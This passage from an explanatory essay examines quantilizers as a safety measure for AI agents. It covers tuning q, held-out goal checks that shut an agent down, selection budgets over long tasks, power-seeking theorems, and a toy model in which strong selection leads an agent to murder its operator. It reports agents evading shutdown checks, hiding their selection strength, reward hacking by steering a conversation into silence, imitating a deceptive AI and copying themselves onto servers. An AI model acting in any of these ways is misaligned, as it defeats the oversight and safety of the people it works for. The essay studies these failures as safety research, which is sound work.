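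Gillen concedes that the method needs very high certainty about values before it permits much selection, and that this will "strongly limit capabilities" until methods for learning values improve. This reply to the charge of weakness therefore works only to the extent that we know the goal well.

The held-out policies must also resemble the ones the agent will meet. The factor 1/q covers the change that selection makes to the mix of policies, but not situations that never occur under γ. In *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?*, Stuart Armstrong asks what a cautious AI should do if it finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. The answer depends on whether the button starts or cancels a launch, and an average over ordinary behaviour can't show which. People can also label only outcomes they can evaluate. Gillen counts both limits among the most important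 open problems.

Gillen replies in part that φ can be easier to extend to new situations than values are. A rule such as "be less sure the further a situation is from the training examples" is simple to learn. An agent that follows it will treat strange policies as very uncertain and may skip them for the same reason it skips noisy top scores. This makes the agent safer in unfamiliar situations, but also less capable.

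Two other critics, Alex Turner and Garrett Baker, had asked which base distribution to use, and whether any suitable cut-off exists if every possible plan is equally likely. Gillen replied that one exists if designers know enough about the goal. But useful plans would be so rare among all possible plans that the agent would have to select extremely strongly, which would require an extremely tight bound. Gillen therefore recommends a base distribution that imitates humans, or one whose outcomes people can evaluate.

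### What a wrong setting does

Armstrong plotted actions by their score and their hidden cost. Most actions have modest scores and low costs. A smaller group has high scores and low costs, and a very small group has the highest scores and enormous costs. The agent mostly draws mediocre actions if q is too high, and keeps only costly ones if q is too low. The three quantilizers in the calculation above show both effects, with the best result at the middle setting. Armstrong also described a case that no q can fix, in which the designers have chosen such a terrible proxy that a high score always brings a high cost.

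As an alternative, he considered keeping every action whose score is within some percentage of the best. This rule is less likely to give mediocre results, but more likely to keep only harmful actions.

*"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* argues that there is no principled way to set q. In one possible world, performance may collapse once q falls below some value, while in another, q may have to be even lower to do any good. Performance might also peak at several values of q. But designers who have a bound on the goal's reliability can set q in a principled way, by choosing the value that gives the best guarantee across all the worlds the bound allows. If those worlds need very different values of q, the guarantee will be poor, and only better information about the goal can improve it.

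Whether the true reward has several peaks matters to designers who hope to find the right setting by testing. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or turns exactly once. Designers could then increase selection until the true reward starts to fall. But the conditions can fail. Suppose the top 1% of plans by score are each worth 10, the next 9% are worth nothing, the next 10% are worth 8 and the rest are worth nothing. A quantilizer's average falls from 4.5 at q = 0.2 to 1 at q = 0.1, then rises to 10 at q = 0.01. The AI Safety Camp team found that expected true value also rose and fell repeatedly when errors came from several sources.

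The effect of a proxy's errors also depends on which outputs it overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two flawed proxies on the same small set of outputs, using a method that gradually shifts probability toward high scores. The true reward starts at 0.31. With a proxy that overrates rare, poor outputs, the reward rises to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 under heavy optimization. With a proxy that most overrates a common output, the reward falls from the start. The largest overestimate is 0.9 in both cases, so designers couldn't distinguish the proxies by their worst error. The average error over γ is more informative because an error on a common output adds much more to it.

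Liu and colleagues show how much the right setting can vary. They trained their worst-case method in four simulations, using values of the assumed correlation r from 0.1 (little trust in the proxy) to 0.9 (high trust).

| Simulation | True reward of the reference policy | Settings of r that beat it | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | 0.3 and 0.4 | −733 |
| Tomato watering | 5.96 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 8.24 |
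| Pandemic | −12.0 | 0.7 to 0.9 | −11.0 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −79.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 | −33.3 |

No single setting works in all four. Very cautious settings often did worse than the reference policy, although in theory too much caution should at worst leave the agent about as good as that policy. Some of the damage probably came from imperfect training rather than from the limit itself.

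More encouragingly, Liu and colleagues chose r without needing the true reward. They picked the setting with the best worst-case return, and it beat the reference policy in all four simulations. For tomato watering, they report choosing 0.4, although the worst-case return in their results is better at 0.2. Both settings beat the reference policy. They still say there is no principled way to choose r when it is unknown.

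They suggest estimating r from samples that have true labels and using the lower end of the confidence interval. If 100 independent samples gave an estimate of 0.7, the 95% interval would run from about 0.58 to 0.79, and designers would use 0.58. Samples from successive moments in a simulation resemble each other, so the real interval would usually be wider. They also suggest choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall compared with the best policy for the true r.

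### Holding back part of the goal

Gillen's *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (January 2025) uses held-out data differently. It proposes that designers describe the goal in several ways, let the agent optimize for some of the descriptions, and use the rest as a check. If the goal is to have hot coffee on a desk within five minutes, the check might include normal energy use in the building and no loud noises. A plan that passes the check without having been optimized to pass it is probably not exploiting a loophole. If the plan fails, the agent shuts down. Gillen compares quantilizers to regularization, which uses penalties to keep a statistical model from fitting noise, and the new check to testing a model on fresh data.

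This could reduce the agent's ability less than quantilizing does, because the agent can carry out its best plan whenever that plan passes the check. A commenter objected that a clever, unexpected solution and an exploited loophole have the same structure, so a system that blocks one will block the other. Gillen answered that a loophole depends on a difference between the stated goal and the real one, and that a check containing only things people really want will not block good solutions. They largely agreed in the end that the loss of ability depends on what goes into the check. For example, one item on Gillen's list requires the agent to use the kettle in the kitchen, which describes how people expect the coffee to be made and would rule out a better way of making it.

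If designers keep revising the goal until a plan passes the check, they have in effect trained on the check. Reusing the test data for a reliability bound would cause the same problem. An agent that knows about the check may also try to get around it. Gillen proposes giving the agent a goal that makes it want an honest result from the check, but this requires control over the agent's beliefs that could be very hard to achieve.

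Gillen now says that most of his writing from before mid-2023 doesn't represent his current views on how hard alignment is. The January 2023 post falls in that period. Its optimism about using such agents for alignment research may depend on his earlier views, but its mathematics doesn't.

### Building such an agent

The January 2023 post also addresses whether this agent could be efficient enough to compete with alternatives. Sampling thousands of complete plans and ranking them would be far too slow, but Gillen notes that a common way of training language models can produce the same result. If training rewards each plan a with log L(a) and penalizes KL divergence from γ, the ideal strategy chooses plans with probability proportional to γ(a)·L(a). Setting L to 1 above the cut-off and to 0 below it gives an exact quantilizer.

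The log of zero is infinitely negative, so designers would use a small positive number instead. With a cut-off at the top 10% and L = 0.001 below it, the agent draws a plan from below the cut-off about 0.9% of the time, and the cost bound holds with q = 0.1009. Designers would still need a way to compute L for one plan without examining all the others. Gillen had no fast method and asked readers for one. A system trained this way might also learn to hide how strongly it was selecting.

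An agent also has to plan in stages, because it can't foresee everything that will happen. Gillen proposes choosing the first action with the same probability that it appears in plans drawn from the full strategy, then choosing the second in the same way given the first, and so on. This resembles quantilizing each action separately if the actions affect cost independently, but if they interact, the agent has to consider them together. A planner could also work backwards from the goal and select among intermediate steps. If done exactly, this gives the same distribution over whole plans as sampling them at once, so it keeps the same guarantee. A commenter doubted that exact versions would often be available, since a series of individually ordinary actions can add up to a very unusual plan.

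## Why long tasks use up the allowance

The factor 1/q in the cost bound is the agent's allowance for the whole task. If the agent selects separately at each step, the factors multiply. Keeping the best 1% of actions at each of 100 steps gives a factor of 100 per step and 10²⁰⁰ for the whole plan. An agent with a fixed total allowance must therefore keep nearly all of its actions at each step of a long task. This is the difficulty behind MIRI's caveat about repeated games.

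### Selecting once or at every step

Taylor illustrated the difference with two independent games. In each game, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. Under the base distribution, the agent picks both numbers uniformly at random, so it earns 1 in total on average.

Suppose the agent quantilizes each game separately with q = 0.125. It draws each number from the range 0.875 to 1, which averages 0.9375, so it earns 1.875 on average across the two games. The pair of numbers always falls in a square with an area of 1/64, where the base distribution lands once in 64 tries on average. If all the hidden cost lies in that square, the agent incurs 64 times as much as the base distribution does.

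Now suppose the agent quantilizes the pair with q = 0.125. It keeps the best eighth of pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5. On a graph these pairs form a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1), so their average total is (1.5 + 1.5 + 2)/3, or about 1.67. The agent chooses no pair more than 8 times as often as the base distribution does, so hidden cost can grow at most eightfold.

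Most of the gap between 1.875 and 1.67 comes from the size of the allowance. If the agent selected in each game separately but had to stay within a total factor of 8, each game could use a factor of √8, or about 2.83. This gives q = 0.354 in each game and a total of 1.65. With only two games, splitting the allowance therefore lowers the total only slightly, from 1.67 to 1.65.

### A hundred steps

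Splitting costs much more on a longer task. Take 100 such games and an allowance of 1,000. The base distribution earns 50. If the agent selects equally at every step, each step may use a factor of

1,000^(1/100) ≈ 1.072,

so q is about 0.933. The agent drops only the lowest 6.7% of numbers at each step. Its average is 1 − 0.933/2 ≈ 0.533 per step, or 53.3 in total. An uneven split does worse. Spending the whole allowance on ten steps, with q = 0.5 at each, earns 52.5, and spending it all on one step earns 50.5.

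An agent that selects among whole plans does better. The total of 100 random numbers roughly follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(100/12), or 2.89. The best 0.1% of a bell curve averages about 3.37 standard deviations above the mean, so this agent earns

50 + 3.37 × 2.89 ≈ 59.7.

Each agent keeps exactly a thousandth of all possible plans. The step-by-step agent rejects any plan with a single number below 0.067, however good the rest of the plan is, and keeps many mediocre plans because they have no numbers that low. The other agent keeps the plans with the highest totals.

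The table shows what happens to both agents as the task gets longer and the allowance stays at 1,000.

| Steps | Base distribution | Selecting at each step | Selecting among whole plans | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 53.3 | 59.7 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,003.5 | 5,097 | 10,000 |

The objection that quantilizers are too weak is most convincing for long tasks. Selecting at each step never adds more than about 3.5 points, however long the task. The gain from selecting among whole plans grows with the square root of the number of steps, but the room for improvement grows in proportion to the number of steps. The whole-plan agent therefore achieves about 19% of the possible improvement at 100 steps and 2% at 10,000. A bigger allowance helps only a little. At 100 steps, raising it from a thousand to a million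 increases the total from 59.7 to about 64.

### Plans that follow a pattern

The calculation assumes that the numbers in a plan are independent under the base distribution, so good and bad luck mostly cancel within a plan. But a person who is careful at one step is often careful at the next, which makes some whole plans much better than others. In the extreme case, each plan is a single random number repeated 100 times, and the best 0.1% of plans earn 99.95 on average.

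In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use a language-model experiment to show how much an agent can do when behaviour follows a pattern. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and gave it more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The base policy was an ordinary text-predicting model, and the agent's KL divergence from it was limited to a total of either 10 or 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) over the whole conversation. Because divergence uses logarithms, the amounts from each token (a word or piece of a word) add up instead of multiplying. A quantilizer that keeps one plan in 22,000 uses about 10 nats.

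Each transcript ended at 256 tokens, so even the larger budget came to only about 0.08 nats per token. The step-by-step agent in the 100-step game uses about 0.07 nats per step and achieves very little. But the teacher with 20 nats learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing back, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used much of its budget in the first few turns. Once the silence was established, the base model predicted more of it, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The teacher with 10 nats managed this only part of the time.

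When the conversation was longer but the budget stayed the same, silence remained about as common with the smaller budget and became more common with the larger one. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to count total divergence rather than divergence per token. They also proved a related result for an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis. After an event that has never happened before, an agent can switch to a nearly score-maximizing policy, and the total divergence this requires depends on how simple the goal and the event are to describe, not directly on how many steps remain.

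A small allowance can greatly change how an agent behaves over a long task. The agent will use it for whichever pattern scores best, and if the score is flawed, that pattern may be a bad one. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the base model's teacher above the 20-nat agent's about 89% of the time.

### When hidden cost simply adds up

Designers could also question whether the factors from different steps really need to multiply. Suppose the hidden cost of a plan is the sum of separate costs, c₁(a₁) + c₂(a₂) and so on, one for each action. If the agent quantilizes every step with the same q, and the steps don't affect each other, the cost bound applies to each term:

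expected total cost ≤ (1/q) · (expected total cost under γ).

The agent can then use the full allowance at every step. With q = 0.001, it earns 99.95 out of 100, and hidden cost still grows at most a thousandfold. If designers can rely on this additive assumption, the weakness on long tasks disappears.

Taylor devised a share-trading example to show how the assumption can fail. An AI buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the base distribution makes the two equally likely. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the AI happens to sell in exactly the right minutes, that program is a dangerous AI.

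No single trade does any harm. Each has a probability of one half under the base distribution, so someone who assumes that harms simply add up across trades would conclude that the AI is at most twice as dangerous as random trading. But the base distribution would produce that particular sequence with probability 1 in 2^1,000,000. The example shows only that the additive assumption can hide enormous harm. Taylor didn't claim that selecting at each step would lead to this outcome, and her intuition was that it is usually safe.

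Harm can also build up across steps in more ordinary ways. Suppose a small market crashes if the agent sells 20 times in a row. The base distribution does this in about one in a million runs of 20 trades. An agent with q = 0.5 whose score favours selling does it every time, although under the additive assumption the hidden cost should at most double.

Taylor asked whether a weaker assumption could allow selection at each step while ruling out the trading scheme. One candidate is a limit on how many steps can combine to cause harm. If γ draws the steps independently and each part of the hidden cost depends on at most m of them, the total hidden cost grows by a factor of at most (1/q)^m. The results for the 100-step game with an allowance of 1,000 are as follows.

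| Steps that can combine to cause harm (m) | q at each step | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 99.95 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 75 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 59.7 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 53.3 |

Selecting at each step beats selecting among whole plans until m reaches about 32. Designers who can rule out harms that take many steps to build up can therefore recover much of the lost performance. But they need a good reason for the value of m they choose, because testing individual actions won't reveal a harm that appears only when 20 of them occur together.

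Designers could also apply the limit to only part of the agent's behaviour. In its announcement of the quantilizer paper, MIRI calls this "targeted-impact" quantilization, where the agent must have a low impact in some restricted domain but not necessarily overall. If only ten of the 100 steps could affect that domain, the agent could maximize on the other 90 and select among ten-step plans for the rest, for a total of about 97.9. But designers would have to know where serious harm could occur, which the original guarantee doesn't require.

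### Limiting the time spent in each state

On most long tasks, an action also changes the situation the agent faces next. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) and a longer companion post extended quantilizing to such tasks. The setting is a finite *Markov decision process*, which consists of a list of states, a list of actions, a score for each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reference policy takes the place of the base distribution.

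Hidden cost is an unknown penalty on each state, never negative, and it adds up over the states the agent visits, with later ones counting for less. Suppose it averages at most k under the reference policy. For each state, compare the share of time that the agent spends there with the share that the reference policy spends there, again giving later moments less weight. The agent's guarantee is then

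expected score − k × (the largest of these ratios).

This resembles Taylor's k/q, but shares of time don't multiply as a task gets longer. An agent that spends twice as much time in some state as people do has a ratio of 2 there, whether the task lasts ten steps or ten million.

An ordinary quantilizer could put all its probability on the best-scoring states. Here the agent may be unable to reach those states or stay in them, so the best policy isn't always a top fraction of the reference policy. Suppose a machine can rest, work normally or work fast, scoring 0, 1 or 3, and must rest for one step after each fast step. People rest it 20% of the time, run it normally 70% and run it fast 10%, so its average score is 1. If the hidden penalty averages 0.05, imitating people guarantees 0.95 in the long run.

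The best policy in this case alternates between working fast and resting. It scores 1.5 on average, the most any policy can score, so caution does not lower the score. It works fast five times as often as people do, so the hidden penalty averages at most 0.25, leaving a guaranteed average of at least 1.25. If the hidden penalty averaged 0.2 when people ran the machine, the best policy would run it fast only a ninth of the time. That policy would guarantee 0.89, compared with 0.80 for imitating people and 0.50 for always alternating.

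The longer post proves that, when the weight on later steps shrinks at a constant rate, some best policy needs to know only the current state, although it may have to choose at random. It also gives a method for finding a policy as close to the best as designers like in *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy's companion post shows how to find an exact solution in polynomial time when all the numbers are fractions.

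The exact method uses a linear program, an optimization problem in which every condition is a weighted sum, so designers don't have to generate and rank complete plans. Its unknowns are the guarantee and the share of time that the agent spends taking each action in each state. The shares must add up to 1, fit the way actions move the agent between states, and give no time to states that the reference policy never visits. For every state, the guarantee can be no higher than the expected score minus k times that state's ratio. The program finds the highest guarantee that meets these conditions, and dividing each action's share by the total for its state gives the policy.

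Polynomial time is less reassuring when the number of states is huge. The method also assumes designers know how actions change the state. Kosoy left for later work the cases where the agent must learn this, can't observe the whole state or faces a continuous range of states.

The share-trading harm fits the setting only if each state includes a record of all past trades. That makes the number of possible states enormous. It also brings back the original problem, because spending more time in a state with a full record means choosing that exact history more often, so the ratios are again those of whole plans.

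Laidlaw and colleagues provide some evidence on whether limits of this type preserve useful performance. In four simulations, they compared a chi-squared penalty on the agent's choice of action in each state with a chi-squared penalty on the states it visits and the actions it takes over time. The table gives the true reward at each penalty's best strength, with the traffic and glucose rewards in thousands.

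| Simulation | Base policy | Penalty on each choice | Penalty on states and actions encountered | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the glucose simulation, giving slightly less insulin each time looks almost normal at any one step, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalizing each choice didn't improve on the base policy. Penalizing the states and actions encountered closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and the policy trained on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that, in general, almost no penalty on individual choices can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

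These penalties limit an average, while Kosoy's method limits the largest ratio, so the simulations don't test a quantilizer directly. They still suggest that an agent can remain useful over many steps if designers limit where it ends up instead of each choice it makes. But the gain in the pandemic simulation was small, so this approach may not help much in every setting.

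## How much ability a few bits of selection add

Long tasks are hard for a quantilizer because it has to spread its allowance of selection over many steps. Critics also doubt that the allowance helps much even when the agent uses all of it on one choice. If ordinary plans differ only moderately in quality, even the best of a million isn't far above average, and the agent needs a very small q to reach it.

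### Bits and tails

Suppose the scores of ordinary plans follow a bell curve. If the cut-off for the top fraction q lies z standard deviations above the mean, and h(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, the plans above the cut-off average

h(z)/q

standard deviations above the mean. For q = 0.01, the cut-off is 2.33, the height is 0.0267 and the average is 2.67. The table compares this with two distributions that have longer tails, the exponential distribution and the Pareto distribution with exponent 2.

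| Fraction kept (q) | Bits of selection | Bell curve: gain in standard deviations | Exponential: gain in standard deviations | Pareto: multiple of the average score | Most that hidden cost can grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.76 | 2.30 | 3.2 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 2.67 | 4.61 | 10 | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 10 | 3.37 | 6.91 | 32 | 1,000 times |
| 0.000001 | 20 | 4.95 | 13.8 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 times |

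On the bell curve, going from the top 1% to the top one in a million raises the gain from 2.67 to 4.95, which is less than double, but makes the worst-case hidden harm 10,000 times larger. The gain grows roughly with the square root of the number of bits, so doubling the gain takes between three and four times as many bits, while each additional bit doubles the worst-case harm.

How much an improvement of five standard deviations matters depends on how much ordinary plans vary. Suppose ordinary plans for cutting a factory's energy use save 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best 1% of plans save about 15%, and the best one in a million save about 20%. A radical redesign that saved 60% would be 25 standard deviations above the mean, and if savings followed a bell curve exactly, the agent would need more than 450 bits of selection to find it.

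Selection raises the expected score much more when scores have a long tail. With exponential scores, each bit adds the same 0.69 standard deviations, however many came before. With Pareto scores, every two bits double the expected score, which is why selection helped so much on the Pareto task in the earlier tuning example. If scores are never negative, the cap of γ(a)/q on each action's probability limits the expected score to 1/q times the average, just as it limits hidden cost. Over 20 bits, the expected Pareto score grows about a thousandfold, while this limit grows about a millionfold. A long tail in the proxy scores may still come from the proxy's errors.

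A few bits can also be enough when a task either succeeds or fails. If ordinary behaviour succeeds with probability s, and every success scores higher than every failure, then a quantilizer with q no larger than s always succeeds. A task that people complete half the time needs one bit of selection, and one they complete 1% of the time needs about 6.6 bits. The counting argument against quantilizers is therefore strongest for tasks that ordinary behaviour almost never completes.

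### What each bit costs to find

A quantilizer also has to find the good plans. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) considers an agent built on a generative model, a system trained to produce new examples like those in its training data. Designers would train the model on human writing, then have it continue a passage in which a good person explains how they will do some task. To quantilize, they would draw about 1/q answers and keep the best one.

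Selecting from the top fraction q of answers gives log₂(1/q) bits of selection and takes about 1/q samples. Ten bits take about 1,000 answers, and twenty bits take about a million. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the extra 999,000 answers add only 1.6 standard deviations. Jermyn concluded that developers would probably do better using the computing power to train a bigger model for longer.

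A rough price comparison suggests that a developer who starts with selection will usually reach a point where a better model is the cheaper improvement. In the discussion of *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, a commenter described a practical method: estimate the score at the chosen percentile from a batch of samples, then keep drawing answers until one beats it. With q = 0.1, this takes ten draws per answer on average and gains 1.76 standard deviations. Leaving out training costs, a model that costs ten times as much to run is therefore a better buy if its average answer beats the smaller model's by more than that. The next tenfold increase in spending on selection adds only 0.91 standard deviations, and the one after that only 0.70, so a larger model has less to beat each time.

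Jermyn also objected that the agent becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. With q = 1, the model imitates a random good person, who is very unlikely to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. If designers instead ask for an extremely capable person, the model might imitate a biologist whose valuable invention also happens to make engineered pandemics easier. With many samples, the agent can find the work of biologists more capable than any alive today, or of a deceptive AI pretending to be a human biologist. Each gain in power comes from answers that are less likely under the designers' trusted distribution, which weakens the guarantee. Jermyn wondered whether Taylor's targeted-impact version avoided this trade-off, but couldn't see how it differed from ordinary quantilizing.

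One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that don't use a generative model, not to make generative models themselves safer. The commenter had in mind cases where the training data really are safe and the task needs little filtering. This is a fair correction, because nothing limits the hidden harm a maximizer can do. But the commenter also concedes that the method suits tasks that need only a few bits of selection.

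The same commenter thought developers might avoid the extra computation by training a student model on the filtered answers. Collecting 10,000 training examples from the top 0.1% would take about 10 million draws, but each later answer from the student would take only one. This largely answers Jermyn's objection about computation if people use the student often enough, but it doesn't change how little each extra bit adds on a bell curve. The commenter also expected the tradeoff between filtering and safety to matter less than the danger that the training data were never safe.

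Another commenter suggested repeating the process, so that the model keeps learning from its own outputs and its standard for good work gradually rises. The gain depends on how the student generalizes. If each round keeps the better half of the answers and the student copies them exactly, ten rounds leave it with the top 1 in 1,024 of the original distribution. Selecting ten bits at once gives the same gain, about 3.37 standard deviations, and the same ceiling on hidden cost. The student can do better only by producing answers that the original model produced more rarely or not at all, and the original guarantee doesn't cover those. Jermyn granted that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden switch to imitating a deceptive AI. He didn't find this very comforting, since a continuous path could still lead from a median human to a very dangerous model.

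Another comment pointed out that the guarantee disappears if hidden cost has no upper limit, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. Strictly, the cost bound needs a limit only on the average hidden cost under γ. But if a single plan can do unlimited harm, designers can't establish that average from samples, because the samples could miss a disaster large enough to outweigh everything else.

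### A quantilizer as an optimizer with a short message

In a November 2021 LessWrong post titled "Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output", the user itaibn0 offered another way to think about bits of selection. itaibn0 argued that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ performs about as well, on any goal, as a perfect optimizer that can output only n bits. One of them may need a fixed number of extra bits, c, to match the other, and the proof covers both directions.

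A quantilizer can do at least as well as an optimizer that picks the best strategy a program of n bits can describe. Assume that the base distribution picks programs roughly as if by flipping a coin for each bit, so that any particular n-bit program has a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ for some constant c. If the quantilizer draws from the top q = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ of the base distribution, ranked by score, the optimizer's strategy has enough probability to fill that fraction by itself, so every strategy the quantilizer draws scores at least as well.

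We can show that the optimizer can match the quantilizer by using a pseudo-random number generator, a short program whose output looks random but is the same every time. The generator produces a fixed list of strategies that resemble draws from the base distribution. About one in 2ⁿ of them belongs to the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ, so one almost certainly appears within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. Writing down its position takes n bits plus a few more. The generator and the instruction to carry out the strategy at that position take a fixed number of bits. The optimizer can therefore send a message that produces a typical quantilizer strategy, and it will send a different message only if that message scores higher.

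By this count, a quantilizer with q of one in a million resembles a perfect optimizer that can send 20 bits, or two and a half characters of plain text. Despite this small output, itaibn0 concluded that quantilizers are unsafe. People at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and were generally not satisfied with the idea. If a quantilizer is an optimizer with restricted output, it has the same problems.

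The equivalence depends on a broad base distribution over programs, and the first direction fails for a human-like distribution. People might never carry out some short but catastrophic program, so γ could give it a probability of zero. An optimizer with enough output could send that program, but no quantilizer would run it, however small its q. The second direction still works if the recipient has a model of human behaviour and can use the bits to choose among the model's outputs.

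A commenter used a coffee-making robot to compare selecting from random actions with selecting from human ones. Nearly all random motor commands leave the robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer that selects among them needs an astronomically small q to do anything useful. If people instead steer the robot with a joystick and make coffee about half the time, a quantilizer that selects from their best 25% of attempts does better than they do. It is equivalent to a human imitator whose random choices a superintelligent optimizer controls with a two-bit message. Both quantilizers face a limit on their output, but the second needs only two bits because people already know how to make coffee.

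### When useful selection voids the guarantee

A designer may therefore have to choose between a q too large to be useful and one so small that the guarantee means little. Suppose ordinary behaviour causes a catastrophe once in a billion decisions. If q is 0.01, the guarantee limits the chance of catastrophe to one in 10 million per decision. If q is one in a million, the limit is one in 1,000. An agent that made 1,000 separate decisions at that rate would have a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. If q is one in a billion, the limit is 1, which rules out nothing.

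We can also start from the risk the designers will accept. If the base rate of catastrophe is r and they accept a chance of at most δ per decision, they need

q ≥ r/δ.

With r at one in a billion and δ at one in a million, they can use ten bits. Making ordinary behaviour a thousand times safer would allow twenty bits, but on a bell curve this would raise the gain only from 3.37 to 4.95 standard deviations. They would also struggle to prove that r is so low. Since n tests without a catastrophe support an upper limit on r of about 3/n, even a limit of one in a billion would require about three billion ordinary decisions without a catastrophe.

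A language model's prompt may already use up much of the selection that a quantilizer's safety guarantee allows. Carey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, noted that we can model language models such as GPT-3 as quantilizers because they generate human-like text. But their q equals the probability that a human would have written the prompt, which is so low that any guarantee is very weak. Suppose each word in a ten-word prompt has a one-in-ten chance of following the words before it. The prompt then accounts for 33 bits, and harm could be 10 billion times as likely as in ordinary human text. If the agent also keeps the best of every 1,000 answers, the factor rises to 10 trillion. Designers can avoid counting the prompt's bits by treating the model's answers to the prompt as the base distribution, as Jermyn did. They then need evidence that those answers are safe, because confidence in ordinary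 human text is no longer enough.

The cost bound covers the worst case, so a catastrophe can be unlikely even when the guarantee is void. If catastrophes were unrelated to the score, selection would leave their rate at one in a billion for any q. The danger depends on whether harmful plans tend to score well, and there is an old argument that they do. Plans that gain power help with almost any goal, a pattern that alignment researchers call *instrumental convergence*.

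### Do the best plans seek power?

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved a version of this argument that covers quantilizers. In one example, based on the video game Pac-Man, the player can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and get a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so there are six possible utility functions. If all three outcomes are equally likely under γ, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 gets the best outcome two-thirds of the time and the second-best one-third of the time. It is more likely to die than survive under the two utility functions that rank death highest, and more likely to survive under the other four.

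The general theorem considers a finite set of options, all equally likely under γ. Suppose one group of options contains n copies of a smaller group, as the two fruits contain two copies of death, and swapping any copy with the smaller group leaves the full set of options unchanged. If we rearrange any utility function's values among the outcomes in every possible way, at least n times as many arrangements make the quantilizer favour the larger group as make it favour the smaller one. Seeking power, in the sense of keeping options open, tends to lead to the larger group.

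So quantilizing doesn't remove the tendency, but much of the tendency comes from giving the outcomes equal probabilities. An agent with q = 1, which ignores its goal and picks among the three Pac-Man outcomes at random, still survives two-thirds of the time. Turner's summary, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, limits the result to quantilizers with "a uniform prior over plans". The paper conjectures that the result also holds for other base distributions if every option in the larger group is at least as likely under γ as every option in the smaller group. A distribution that imitates humans wouldn't meet this condition if people are much less likely to try to seize power than to do their jobs.

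The theorem also counts rearranged utility functions regardless of which ones designers would actually choose. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* examines how much such theorems bear on the likelihood that AI will soon threaten humanity's existence.

Turner and Tadepalli's central concept, *retargetability*, helps explain why usefulness and safety conflict. An agent is retargetable if changing its goal can move it from one kind of outcome to another. Turner and Tadepalli expect more impressive algorithms to be more retargetable, because a useful agent must be able to do many different tasks. A quantilizer limits retargetability, because no goal can make it choose a group of outcomes more than half the time unless γ gives that group a probability greater than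 q/2. As q shrinks, designers can direct the agent toward rarer achievements, but also toward rarer harms if the goal is flawed.

### A toy model of rare but useful harm

In *The murderous shortcut*, Thomas Kwa (2024) worked out a simple game in which γ makes the harmful action extremely rare. An AI must place N bricks in a row to build a Lego tower while a human operator is present. At each step, under the base distribution, the AI places a normal brick with probability 1/4 and a wobbly brick with probability 1/4. With probability p, it presses a button that murders the human and places a normal brick. Otherwise it does nothing. Safety training has reduced p to 10⁻²⁰. Kwa assumes that capability training then makes the agent draw only from plans that complete the tower, as a sufficiently selective quantilizer would.

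If both kinds of brick are acceptable, the chance that a successful plan contains no murder is

1/(1 + 2p)ᴺ.

If murder is counted as one of the possible ways to place a brick, it becomes the more likely outcome only when the tower reaches about 35 billion billion bricks.

In the other version of the game, the clumsy human knocks the tower over if the agent places a wobbly brick while he is alive. A plan without murder must use a normal brick at every step, which has probability (1/4)ᴺ. After a murder, wobbly bricks are safe as well, so the agent has about twice as many ways to succeed at every later step. The chance of no murder is now

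1 / (1 + 4p·((2 + 4p)ᴺ − 1)/(1 + 4p)).

The term 2ᴺ eventually dominates any fixed p. The table shows how quickly this happens and how many bits the agent needs to complete the tower every time.

| Bricks | Bits of selection | Chance of murder |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 50 | 100 | 0.0045% |
| 60 | 120 | 4.4% |
| 65 | 129 | 60% |
| 75 | 139 | 99.9% |

For a tower of 1,000 bricks, safety training would have to push p down to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Kwa found similar results when the human knocks over the tower only sometimes, when the agent can commit murder only on its first turn, and when the task is a maze with a murderous shortcut. Kwa expects the same of real actions that increase an agent's power. For example, an AI that copies itself onto 1,000 servers has many more ways to succeed as long as the copies keep running.

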